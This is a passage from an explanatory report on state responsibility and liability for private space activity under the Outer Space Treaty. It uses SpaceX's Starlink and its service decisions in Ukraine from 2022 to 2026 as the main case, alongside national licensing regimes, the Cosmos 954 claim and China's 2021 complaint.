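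Listner has a stronger case on what the United States owes other countries, a subject Montgomery expressly leaves aside. If a company leaves for the Moon with no authorization for what it will do there, it has broken no American law on Montgomery's argument. But the United States has breached Article VI by allowing a private activity without the required authorization, and a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to a gap in its own statutes. The stronger Montgomery's case in domestic law, therefore, the further US practice falls short of the treaty. The White House science office came close to admitting this in 2016, when it told Congress that existing rules did not "provide clear avenues" for meeting the country's Article VI obligations for new kinds of mission.

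### The executive order of August 2025

Several Congresses and administrations failed to agree on how to authorize space activities that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026). On 13 August 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025), that gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a way to authorize them. The order's stated aim was speed, and it also directed the Transportation Department to cut back the FAA's launch rules.

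The department's Office of Space Commerce circulated a draft in December 2025 and a revised proposal in March 2026. A company could apply for a Space Commerce Certification for a particular mission and would normally have an answer within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. Under the Office of Space Commerce proposal, officials would have to approve the mission unless they found one of four problems:

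- The company was unlikely or unable to keep its commitments.
- The mission was likely to harm national security.
- It was likely to put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage its foreign relations.
- It created an unacceptable danger to the public or to other operations in space.

The applicant would also have to attest that its spacecraft was not a weapon. Officials would then rely on periodic attestations and limited reports, and look more closely if there were credible signs of non-compliance.

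Certification would address Article VI more directly than the FAA's payload review did, because officials would consider the whole mission and could refuse to certify one that breached the treaty. But certification is voluntary, so the companies most likely to need supervision could decline to apply. The statute the Commerce Department relies on tells it to promote the space industry and gives it no power to forbid anything. Revoking a certificate would hurt a company only if the FCC or the FAA had made the certificate a condition of its own licence, or chose to act on the revocation.

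According to Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* (2026), the scheme also appears to circumvent the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make binding rules. The office presents the scheme's voluntary nature as an advantage because the office can change the requirements quickly as it learns from real applications. But a scheme loose enough to avoid rulemaking cannot easily be strong enough to count as a general system of authorization.

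In August 2026 the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to join a certification trial. Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) explains that certificates issued during the trial have no direct legal effect and that participants still need all their existing licences. In November the office chose four companies from nearly 40 submissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*. Later that month it released the first application form for public comment, according to its web page, *Space Commerce Certification*. In late 2026 there was still no US agency with general authority over what companies do in orbit.

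The scheme would not change anything for Starlink, because communications satellites are not eligible. The office considers them "clearly regulated" already, which is true of their radio signals and debris.

### Britain and the European Union

The Space Industry Act 2018 prohibits anyone from carrying out a space activity from the United Kingdom without a licence. Its definition of a space activity includes operating a space object and "any activity in outer space", so even a type of mission that Parliament did not foresee would need a licence. The Outer Space Act 1986 imposes a similar requirement on British companies and nationals operating abroad.

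The Civil Aviation Authority issues these licences and must be satisfied that the activity is consistent with Britain's international obligations and does not impair national security. It can suspend or revoke a licence, and carrying out a space activity without one is a crime. This arrangement fits the second sentence of Article VI much more closely than the American one does. British officials have authority over a space activity whether or not it involves a rocket or a radio transmitter, but they must still decide what to check, so closer supervision is not guaranteed.

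European Union member states that have their own space laws use them to license space companies. In the collection by Aoki and colleagues, Stephan Hobe counts only about 25 national space laws worldwide and wants states to standardize their requirements. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would set common rules on collisions and debris, cybersecurity and environmental effects. The rules would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the Union, so SpaceX would have to comply to sell Starlink there. The proposal excludes satellites used only for defence or national security.

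The Space Act would not make the Union responsible for these companies under Article VI. The member states are parties to the Outer Space Treaty and the Union is not, so responsibility would stay with them even where the Union wrote the rules. The Act would work more like a condition for entering the European market. It would give Europeans some influence over a company that they neither license to launch nor host, but only while the company wants European customers.

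### When several states could be the appropriate one

Other companies are harder to assign to a single state than SpaceX. OneWeb, a satellite internet company, is based in London and Britain licenses its network, but it has belonged to the French group Eutelsat since 2023. It has launched satellites from French Guiana, Kazakhstan, Russia, India and the United States. It would be strange if every state that had hosted one of these launches also had to supervise the company for years afterwards.

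National laws leave gaps. Setsuko Aoki explains in the same collection that most states regulate space activities both on their territory and by their citizens and companies abroad, but that some regulate only one or the other. A company could be incorporated in a state that regulates only its own territory and control its satellites from a second state that regulates only its own nationals. Neither state's law would require the company to have a licence, and a third state that hosted the launch may have examined only the rocket.

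Aoki holds that the company's national state is internationally responsible for the company's wrongful acts, regardless of what that state's law covers. Hobe assigns authorization to the launching state. In this example, an injured government would bring its claim against a different state under each view. The treaty refers to "the" appropriate state, which suggests there is only one.

The launching state seems the weakest candidate for continuing supervision, because it has little hold over the company once the satellite is in orbit. The state from which the company controls its satellites can inspect the control room and order it to stop, and the state of incorporation can at least regulate the company itself. Nothing in Article VI prevents both from requiring a licence. Two licences would cost the company more, but that is better than leaving it unsupervised, and the two governments could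 agree that one of them would take the lead.

A national regulator can sometimes act against a company even after a launch abroad. In 2018 Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, launched four very small satellites from India. The FCC had refused to license them because it feared that other operators would be unable to track them. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The FCC had power over Swarm wherever the rocket took off, because the company was American and used radio.

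### Starlink's licence and its wartime customers

The FCC licence is where the United States would most naturally regulate whom Starlink serves in a war, if it did so through its ordinary licensing system. The January 2026 grant describes the service area as "Global". Its 16 numbered conditions cover interference, coordination with other radio users, filings with the UN's telecommunications agency, orbits, reports on collisions and failures, and deadlines for launching the satellites. None specifies which countries, armies or people SpaceX must connect or may refuse.

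Two conditions in the FCC grant concern national security. They require SpaceX to coordinate with federal agencies and to avoid interfering with government radio systems. They protect the American military's signals from Starlink interference but do not address which militaries may use Starlink.

The grant comes somewhat closer to regulating customers where it allows the satellites to communicate with "duly authorized" ground stations and user terminals. That wording concerns permission to use radio, so it could matter where a government has not allowed Starlink terminals on its territory. It does not help decide which of two armies on the same front, or which drones, may use the service.

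The grant also incorporates section 309(h) of the Communications Act, which makes every station licence subject to the president's wartime powers over communications. Until a president uses those powers, they do not require SpaceX to serve or refuse anyone. Sanctions licences and government contracts can restrict or secure service to particular customers, but they are separate from the FCC licence.

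SpaceX can therefore connect an army, slow its service or cut it off without breaching any of the 16 licence conditions, as long as it follows the rules on radio and debris. This alone does not put the United States in breach of Article VI, which gives nobody a right to be connected. But if refusing service did breach some other international obligation, the United States would have no specific licence condition it could use to prevent the refusal. Anyone who petitions the FCC over the service in Ukraine also has no specific condition to cite, and would have to rely on something more general, such as the FCC's duty to license in the public interest.

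## Who pays and who can complain: liability, registration and diplomatic claims

A foreign government that objects to something SpaceX has done cannot enforce the company's FCC licence, but it can complain to the United States. If a rocket or satellite has caused damage, the foreign government can claim compensation under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention). If there is no damage, it has to rely on another rule, as China did when two Starlink satellites came near its space station in 2021.

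### Absolute liability on the ground, fault in space

Under the Liability Convention, the launching state pays. As in Article VII, that can also mean a state that procured the launch or hosted it. When OneWeb launched satellites from Kazakhstan, for example, Kazakhstan became a launching state, regardless of Britain's or France's role in the project. If several states qualify, the injured state may demand the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. The injured state therefore avoids the argument over which state is the "appropriate" one under Article VI.

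The injured state's burden of proof depends on where the damage occurs. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so the launching state owes compensation even if everyone involved took every precaution. Pedrazzi calls this "quite unique in international law", and states have not agreed to anything like it for AI. For damage in space to another state's spacecraft or the people aboard, the launching state pays only if the damage was due to its fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". The distinction seems sensible, since a farmer under a satellite's path has not accepted the risk, while anyone who operates a satellite imposes similar risks on others.

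The Convention does not expressly mention private launches, so how the phrase about persons applies to them depends on Article VI. Suppose a Starlink satellite hits a Japanese one because a SpaceX engineer ignored a warning. On the traditional reading of Article VI, the United States is responsible for SpaceX, so the engineer's mistake should be enough for liability. On the narrow reading, the United States could reply that it is not responsible for SpaceX, and Japan might have to show that an American regulator was at fault. Fault may be hard to prove on either reading because, as Pedrazzi points out, there are no clear standards of care in orbit.

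Absolute liability has exceptions. A launching state owes less, or nothing, if it proves that the claimant's gross negligence or deliberate act caused the damage. It loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. The Convention also doesn't cover damage to the launching state's own nationals. If part of a SpaceX rocket landed on a house in Texas, an American owner would have to sue in an American court.

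### Registration and jurisdiction

A government needs to know whose satellite fell before it can claim for the damage. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires launching states to register the objects they send into space. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over an object while it is in space. The United States registers Starlink satellites with the UN. Its May 2022 filing, UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2022), even covered satellites that never reached their operational orbit because of a geomagnetic storm that February.

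"Control" in Article VIII means legal authority over the satellite, whether or not an official operates it. The United States can regulate how SpaceX runs a Starlink satellite even when the satellite is over Ukraine or Iran, and neither country gains authority over it by being underneath. Article VIII does not cover the terminals, because they are not launched into space, and a terminal in Kharkiv remains subject to Ukrainian law.

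Pedrazzi argues that the state of registry is also a national state under Article VI, so responsibility and liability tend to fall on the same government. This adds little for Starlink, since the United States already licenses the network and is SpaceX's home state, but it does make it harder for the United States to argue that another state is responsible for the satellites. An American lawyer favouring the narrow reading could still argue that purely private use of a registered satellite is not a national activity of any state.

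### How a government makes a claim

Only governments can bring claims under the Convention. If an international organization suffers the damage, one of its member states must claim for it. An injured person's own state has the first right to claim, followed by the state where the damage occurred and then the state where the person permanently resides. The claimant normally has one year from the damage, or from identifying the launching state, to present its claim through diplomatic channels. It does not have to go through the launching state's courts first, but it cannot pursue both a court case and a diplomatic claim for the same damage.

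If the two governments have not settled within a year of the claimant giving notice that it has submitted its documents, either can demand a Claims Commission. Each government appoints one member, and the two governments choose the chair together or ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one if they cannot agree. A government cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chair can then decide the claim alone. The decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. Otherwise, they need only consider it in good faith.

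Pedrazzi regards this as the Convention's main flaw. When he wrote in 2008, only one government had presented a claim under the Convention, and none had taken a claim to a commission.

### Cosmos 954

Canada made that claim over Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite powered by a nuclear reactor and launched in September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet ambassador said that any pollution would be local and insignificant. Canadian searchers found that all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so, according to the Canadian statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

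Canada turned down a Soviet offer to help with the clean-up and accepted American help instead. The search lasted until October, with a break for the spring thaw. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada claimed only its incremental costs, meaning staff and equipment costs it would not otherwise have had. It left out the American costs, an estimated $3 million, and did not ask for interest on its own costs.

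| Stage of the operation | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | C$12,048,239.11 | C$4,414,348.86 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | C$1,921,904.55 | C$1,626,825.84 |
| Total | C$13,970,143.66 | C$6,041,174.70 |

Canada did not need to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, because the debris had landed on the ground. Showing damage was harder, since the debris had hurt nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada argued that radioactive fragments had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. On this argument, it could recover its clean-up costs because the Convention requires compensation that restores the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage.

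The Canadian government also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and on general international law. It claimed that the satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty merely by entering its airspace and leaving debris on its land. Schwartz and Berlin found the argument from trespass alone extremely weak. No earlier decision on falling satellites supported it, and they thought it incompatible with the Convention.

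Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the anniversary of the crash. Negotiations began about a year later. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" concerning the satellite. This was just under half of what Canada had claimed and little more than a fifth of what it had spent. The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

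The case shows that a government can get money under these rules without proving fault, but it is a weak precedent on what counts as damage because the two sides settled. The General Assembly partly addressed that question in 1992 by declaring that compensation under the Convention should include search, recovery and clean-up costs. Its resolution deals with nuclear power sources in space and is not binding, although Pedrazzi thinks it matters a great deal for how lawyers interpret the Convention.

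Other governments have let smaller incidents pass. Schwartz and Berlin retell a newspaper story that falling American debris killed a cow in Cuba and that students then demonstrated outside the US embassy with cows and bulls, but they found no sign of an official claim. Australia made no claim when the American space station Skylab fell there in 1979, although NASA's general counsel had said the United States would pay for any damage.

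### How the cost reaches the company

If a SpaceX rocket damages a village abroad, the Liability Convention makes the United States pay, not SpaceX. The US Code passes part of that cost back to the company by requiring it, as a condition of its launch licence, to buy insurance or show that it can pay, up to the "maximum probable loss" that officials calculate for its activity. Officials can require at most $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. The insurance must also protect the US government at no cost to it.

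Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government may pay successful third-party claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion for a single launch or re-entry. That limit is in 1989 dollars and rises with inflation, so it is now more than twice as high. Congress must still provide the money, and the government does not cover a company's wilful misconduct.

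Suppose officials set the insurance for a launch at $200 million and the rocket does $900 million of damage in Morocco. If the victims sued the company and won, its insurer would pay $200 million and the government could pay the other $700 million. If Morocco claimed under the Liability Convention instead, the United States would owe it the full $900 million and could recover only $200 million of that from the insurance. The Convention doesn't cap liability, so if a disaster cost tens of billions of dollars, the United States would owe far more than the American scheme provides.

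Congress introduced this cover in 1988 to encourage a new industry and has extended it many times, according to SpacePolicyOnline. SpaceNews reported that the latest extension, in the annual defence bill of December 2024, runs to September 2028. SpaceX is now a mature business, which weakens the original reason for the subsidy, but a small competitor might still be unable to insure against a very large accident.

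The insurance rules apply to licensed launches and re-entries, so they do not seem to cover a Starlink satellite that hits another spacecraft three years after launch. The United States could still be liable for that collision if there was fault, but it would need some other legal basis to recover the compensation from SpaceX.

### China's complaint about Starlink

China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations tried the diplomatic route in a note of 3 December 2021, which the UN circulated as *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021). China reported that the satellite Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382, close to the altitude of China's space station. The station moved to avoid it on 1 July, and moved again on 21 October to avoid Starlink-2305, whose path Chinese controllers could not predict because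 the satellite was manoeuvring continuously.

In its note, China relied on Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. It then reminded all the parties of the first sentence of Article VI, which makes states responsible for private activities. China did not invoke the Liability Convention, because there had been no collision and therefore no damage. Nor did it invoke Article IX, the duty of due regard for other states' interests, which would have been a more natural basis for a complaint about dangerous flying. The note therefore connected SpaceX's conduct to the United States without identifying an obligation that the conduct had breached.

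Eight weeks later, the US government disputed the danger in its reply, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations, 2022). US Space Command, which tracks objects in orbit, had not found a high probability of collision in either case. Neither encounter had met its threshold for an emergency warning, so it had sent none. The US government also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact Space Command, the satellites' operator or any other American body before writing to the UN.

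In its reply, the United States called the satellites American and affirmed its support for well-regulated space activity by governments and companies. It did not deny responsibility for Starlink on the grounds that it was a private business. This fits the traditional reading of Article VI but is only modest evidence for it. The reply did not mention Article VI, and because the United States denied there was any danger, it had little need to argue about whose conduct it was.

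In February 2022 a Chinese spokesman answered that officials had e-mailed the American side several times and received no reply, according to SpaceNews. Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022) reported that he also objected to the United States setting the threshold for an emergency by itself. Later that month US officials told Breaking Defense they were still waiting for China's data on the encounters.

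If one of the satellites had hit the station, these disagreements would have become a dispute about fault. China would have had to show that SpaceX or the United States should have acted on a risk that Space Command considered too low for an emergency warning. The United States would probably have argued that China should have shared its data and used the proper contacts. A Claims Commission could have examined the e-mails and tracking data, but neither government could demand a commission because there was no damage.

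### Losses from switching off a service

The Liability Convention defines damage as loss of life, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. This list omits much of what people lose when SpaceX refuses them service. A shop that cannot take card payments loses income, and an army that loses contact with its drones may have to abandon an attack, but neither loss is clearly damage to property.

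Some of the consequences could qualify, such as the death of a wounded soldier whose unit cannot call for evacuation. His government would still have to show that a space object caused the death. Pedrazzi writes that the drafters mainly had physical impact in mind, and that lawyers disagree about whether a satellite could cause damage in other ways, such as by emitting radio waves. The causal link must in any case be sufficiently direct. A refusal of service is a harder case than a harmful transmission, because the complaint is that the satellite did not relay a signal, and the enemy wounded the soldier.

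A government could reply that the Convention does not explicitly require an impact, and that cutting off a service on which people's lives depend can be as deadly as falling debris. But liability for damage on the ground is absolute. If a missing signal counted as a cause of damage, the United States might have to pay for deaths after any Starlink outage, even an accidental one, and even if SpaceX had never promised the victims a connection. States are unlikely to have accepted that in 1972.

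Ukraine therefore could not expect compensation under the liability rules for an operation that failed because SpaceX refused service. A claim against SpaceX itself would depend mainly on the contract for the terminals.

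## SpaceX's decisions in Ukraine from 2022 to early 2026

Ukraine's soldiers came to depend on Starlink under written terms that mostly ruled out military use, so SpaceX repeatedly had to decide how much military use to allow. Most of the evidence about who made those decisions, and why, comes from Musk or from anonymous sources.

### The activation of February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and attacked its communications networks. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked Musk for Starlink, and SpaceX switched the service on there and sent terminals. By April, Ukrainian drone crews were using it to find Russian targets. That month, Fitzgerald and Thompson (2022), two lawyers who had served in the US Army, wrote in *What Does Starlink's Participation in Ukrainian Defense Reveal About U.S. Space Policy?* that nobody had identified an American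 law that authorized or restrained SpaceX's part in the war.

The US government soon bought terminals too. USAID, the American aid agency, delivered 5,175 that spring, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Ukraine Response* (2025). It had bought 1,508, and SpaceX had donated the other 3,667. Each came with three months of unlimited service, and SpaceX officials told the inspectors that the company kept serving all of them after that. Other donors later sent far more, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received over 50,000 terminals, about 29,500 of them from Poland, according to Yana Prots of the Kyiv Independent.

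USAID meant its terminals for civilians. The first 175 went to courts, journalists and electricity companies, which signed agreements not to use them for military purposes. USAID drafted similar conditions for the other 5,000 but never got Ukraine's communications agency to sign them, and USAID staff could not explain why. The Ukrainian agency promised in a letter not to use the terminals for military purposes, but the document it eventually signed only made it responsible for their use. Nobody passed on SpaceX's condition that the terminals USAID bought must stay out of Donetsk and Luhansk, and the Ukrainian agency sent 43 USAID-supplied terminals there between May and August 2022.

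These are the best-documented facts in this account, because the inspectors had the purchase records and interviewed people on every side. USAID officials told them that tracking terminals early in the invasion had been "logistically impossible". That is reasonable for March 2022, but it does not explain why USAID did not ask how Ukraine was using the terminals until June 2024, after the inspection had begun.

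### The reported shutdown around Kherson

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in the southern region of Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake it. Three people familiar with the order said that he gave it to Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer, and that staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals in Kherson and other areas that Russia had seized, including part of Donetsk. One of the three dated the shutdown to 30 September, and the others said it was around then.

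Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or how long the outage lasted. The three people believed Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, a concern he expressed later. None of the three described a government request. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, which suggests the officials they reached had not ordered the shutdown. Reuters could not determine whether anyone in the White House or the Pentagon discussed it with Musk afterwards.

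According to a Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces, the shutdown disconnected surveillance drones, left long-range artillery units struggling to aim, and kept Ukrainian troops from surrounding a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. The shutdown delayed the advance, but Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors or answer the agency's questions. In March 2025, Musk had written on X about cutting off Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing."

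The outage is fairly well supported, since people near the front described it and some news outlets reported it at the time. Musk's order is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from the three unnamed people. Soldiers also lose their connection when they cross the edge of an existing geofence, and they cannot tell from the front whether someone has just moved the edge. SpaceX presumably has coverage records that would show which had happened.

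If the three people are right, Musk switched off a service that troops were already using inside Ukraine's internationally recognized territory, on no stated authority except his control of the company. Only the traditional reading of Article VI would make that an act of the United States. Even under that reading, Ukraine would still have to identify a breach.

### The refusal to cover Crimea

The better-known episode also took place in September 2022. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used Starlink to steer drone boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection near the coast, and the attack failed.

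A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast that night, according to Snopes (2023). CNN and the Washington Post reported the claim on 7 September 2023. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there and so had nothing to turn off. He said the Ukrainian government had sent him an emergency request to activate it "all the way to Sevastopol", and that he had refused.

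Isaacson corrected himself the next day. He wrote that the Ukrainians had thought they had coverage as far as Crimea, but they did not, and Musk had declined to provide it. He later explained that he had misunderstood Musk, who "was simply adhering to a policy he had previously implemented", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Fortune (2023) quoted another post in which Isaacson attributed the corrected timing to what Musk "now says". Both versions therefore come from Musk, so the correction is not independent evidence that the first was wrong.

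The corrections also differ from each other. According to the Washington Post's correction, as The Daily Wire quoted it, Musk disabled coverage near Crimea before the attack began, but Musk says there had never been any coverage to disable.

*Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026), published in The Atlantic, gives the account of Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU general who led the mission. He said that before the attack, two undercover agents had taken a Starlink terminal past Crimea on a commercial ship from Romania to Georgia, and it "worked perfectly". On the night of the attack, the leading boat lost its connection about 40 nautical miles from the target. Lukashevych sent two more boats to the same spot, and they also lost their connection as soon as they crossed "a certain line". He concluded that somebody had switched them off.

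A fixed boundary explains what happened to the boats at least as well, because a geofence would have disconnected each boat at the same place. The test voyage is harder to reconcile with Musk's claim that there had never been coverage, unless the ship stayed further from the coast than the boats did. SpaceX could also have set the boundary after the voyage but before the attack. The accounts agree that Ukraine asked SpaceX for help during the operation and did not get it.

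Musk's explanation of his authority changed. In his first posts he relied on his own judgement, writing that saying yes would have made his company "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" and in escalating the conflict. On 11 September 2023 he told a conference that US sanctions had prevented SpaceX from turning on Starlink in Crimea without the government's permission. He added that he would have obeyed a directive from President Biden to do so, but that none came. Snopes asked the Treasury Department whether the sanctions forbade the service but had received no answer by publication.

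Both explanations could be true, since a company can dislike a request that the law also forbids it to grant. If Musk was right about the sanctions, the US government had created the obstacle and could have removed it. Otherwise, the only obstacle was SpaceX's own refusal. There is no evidence in either case that an American official told SpaceX to refuse, and Shuster writes that the SBU had planned the attack with the US military.

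### Payment, drone limits and the Pentagon contract

In October 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could no longer pay for Starlink service in Ukraine. Sacchi (2024), writing for Finabel, an organization of European land force commanders, cites CNN's reporting that SpaceX warned it might cut Ukraine off unless the US government contributed tens of millions of dollars a month. According to the same reporting, SpaceX estimated the cost at $400 million over 12 months. There is no public breakdown of that estimate.

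The warning put Ukraine in a weak position. A donor is normally free to stop giving, and nobody seems to have promised Ukraine's army that the donated service would last. But SpaceX was negotiating over payment for a service that the army was using to fight a war and, by then, could not easily have replaced.

On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes". She said SpaceX had already taken steps to prevent such use but did not describe them. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General, the company restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink to pilot drones after learning of it. A few days later Musk defended the limits as a way to avoid a third world war, according to *Elon Musk insists he’s restricting Ukraine’s access to Starlink* (Hetzner, 2023).

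Nobody has published a measure of how much these limits hampered Ukraine. Lukashevych told Shuster that by the start of 2023 the SBU had hacked the positioning system on its terminals so that Musk could not shut them off at will. If so, SpaceX had less control than its public statements implied. Other units evidently lacked this workaround. When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, terminals stopped working at the border, and the commander of a leading drone unit said that his men "had to find some other solutions".

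In June 2023 SpaceX signed a contract with the US Defense Department to continue providing Starlink to Ukraine. As a paying customer, the department may have gained a say in where the service works, but the contract's terms are secret, as Joshua Stein pointed out in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Attribution under the ordinary rules would depend on whether those terms allow an official to order SpaceX to serve or refuse a particular area.

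In February 2025, Reuters reported that one of President Trump's envoys had pressed Ukraine in negotiations by threatening to cut off its access to Starlink. The report suggested that some American officials believed they could stop the service. Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, later told Shuster that he did not know how true the reports were. Soon after the Reuters report, the United States paused its military aid and intelligence for about a week, but Shuster does not report that Starlink service stopped.

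### How Russian forces got Starlink

SpaceX denies doing business with Russia, and Musk promised to disable any account that the Russian military registered. Russian units got terminals anyway, and evidence of this emerged in 2024, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Traders imported the terminals through third countries and opened accounts in the names of people living there. These accounts could look to SpaceX like those of ordinary foreign customers.

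It was not obvious how to stop this without harming Ukraine, because a geofence around the front would have disconnected both armies. Enforcing SpaceX's own terms consistently would also have restricted Ukraine. SpaceX maintains that those terms prohibit putting Starlink on weapons, according to *What Iran’s Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine’s Drone War Reveal*, a Military.com article, and Ukraine was doing that as well.

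From late 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon regularly posted videos of Starlink-guided drones hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. Starlink terminals made the drones hard to jam and let pilots steer them all the way to the target. On 27 January 2026 a Russian drone hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Several outlets reported that it carried a Starlink terminal, but nobody has independently confirmed this, according to *Blocarea Starlink reduce capacitatea de coordonare pe front a trupelor rusești* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian summary of BBC reporting. Another drone flew past the windows of government offices in Kyiv that month. Ukrainian officials went directly to Musk with evidence that Russia had steered it through Starlink.

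### The registration list of February 2026

Fedorov, by then the defence minister, and his staff proposed a two-stage plan to Musk's team. By 31 January, Starlink was disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than about 90 kilometres per hour, or 80 by one drone commander's account. The limit grounded Ukrainian attack drones as well as Russian ones, and the commander waited several days for SpaceX to lift it for his drones.

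SpaceX then restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on a list that the defence ministry approved. Fedorov announced the list on 2 February. Soldiers registered through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website. A source familiar with the work told Shuster that SpaceX wrote the software in about a day. Fox Business' *Russian forces lose key battlefield advantage after Starlink terminals abruptly shut down* reports that Russian military bloggers complained of a mass failure that began on the evening of 4 February. These complaints are good evidence that the list worked, since they came from the side that lost service.

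The list can fail if a registered owner is dishonest. Russian agents tried to bribe Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and the SBU said it had arrested a couple in the Odesa region who had agreed to do it for $30.

Ukraine asked for the list, but Musk seems to have made the decision to build it. The source familiar with the work said SpaceX's managers told the team to put "no limits" on helping Ukraine, and called this "a political decision from Elon for sure". Musk did not tell Shuster why he had changed his mind. On X, he said the purpose was to stop Russia's "unauthorized use" of Starlink. There is no public sign that Washington ordered it.

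The list complicates attribution because a Ukrainian ministry now decides which terminals work and an American company carries out the decision. If the ministry instructs SpaceX to refuse a terminal, the refusal could be Ukraine's act under the ordinary rules of attribution and also the United States' act under the traditional reading of Article VI. Disconnecting smuggled terminals seems unlikely to have breached either state's obligations, but attribution would matter if the ministry left a hospital off the list.

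### What the cut-off did to Russian forces

The most reliable public assessment is in a report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American spending on the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and US European Command told the inspectors that the loss of thousands of terminals had left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded". Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres during the first quarter of 2026, its first net gain since 2023.

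Politico's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports an earlier Agence France-Presse calculation of roughly 77 square miles (200 square kilometres) for the days after the shutdown, based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. The two figures are consistent, since Agence France-Presse's covers a much shorter period.

It is unknown how much of that land Ukraine gained because of the list. On 10 February, less than a week after the terminals stopped working, Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that Russian troops also relied on (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Moscow may therefore have caused some of the confusion in Russian units. The inspectors' report does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

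The cut-off helped Ukraine win a local battle but did not change the balance of the war. In late March the DIA still judged that Russia had the overall advantage, and even that its command system was more effective than Ukraine's.

### Strikes behind the front and inside Russia

SpaceX's objection to offensive use had largely disappeared inside Ukraine by the spring of 2026. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones with SpaceX links were hitting moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front line. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Musk allowed this in Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine but still restricted the service inside Russia.

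Ukraine wanted that restriction lifted too. In the Oval Office on 28 July, Zelenskyy asked Trump for help, according to a person familiar with the meeting, and Trump did not commit. Senator Mike Rounds, who heard a similar request, said Ukraine wanted to make its longer-range weapons more accurate.

Reports differ on whose consent Ukraine needed. Mascaro and colleagues write that Zelenskyy sought Trump's help to get Musk's permission. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that the defence ministry sought American approval, along with more than $1 billion in funding. This matters for state responsibility because, if Ukraine needs Trump's approval, his refusal would be an act of the United States, whatever Musk thought.

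### The arguments over SpaceX's conduct

In his defence, Musk told Isaacson in 2022 that "Starlink was not meant to be involved in wars." He said it was for watching Netflix, going to school online and doing "good peaceful things, not drone strikes". Shotwell likewise said the company had intended the terminals for hospitals, banks and families.

He also argues that the danger of escalation was real. A former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior American officials shared his fear of a Russian nuclear response. Isaacson wrote in his correction that Musk was "probably" right that helping the attack on Sevastopol would have caused a major war.

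Finally, Musk denies that he was obliged to obey Ukraine. At the 2023 conference he said that the Ukrainian government was not in charge of American people or companies, and that it had not warned SpaceX of the Crimea operation. In September 2022 the Pentagon had no contract for the service, and SpaceX was providing much of it at its own expense.

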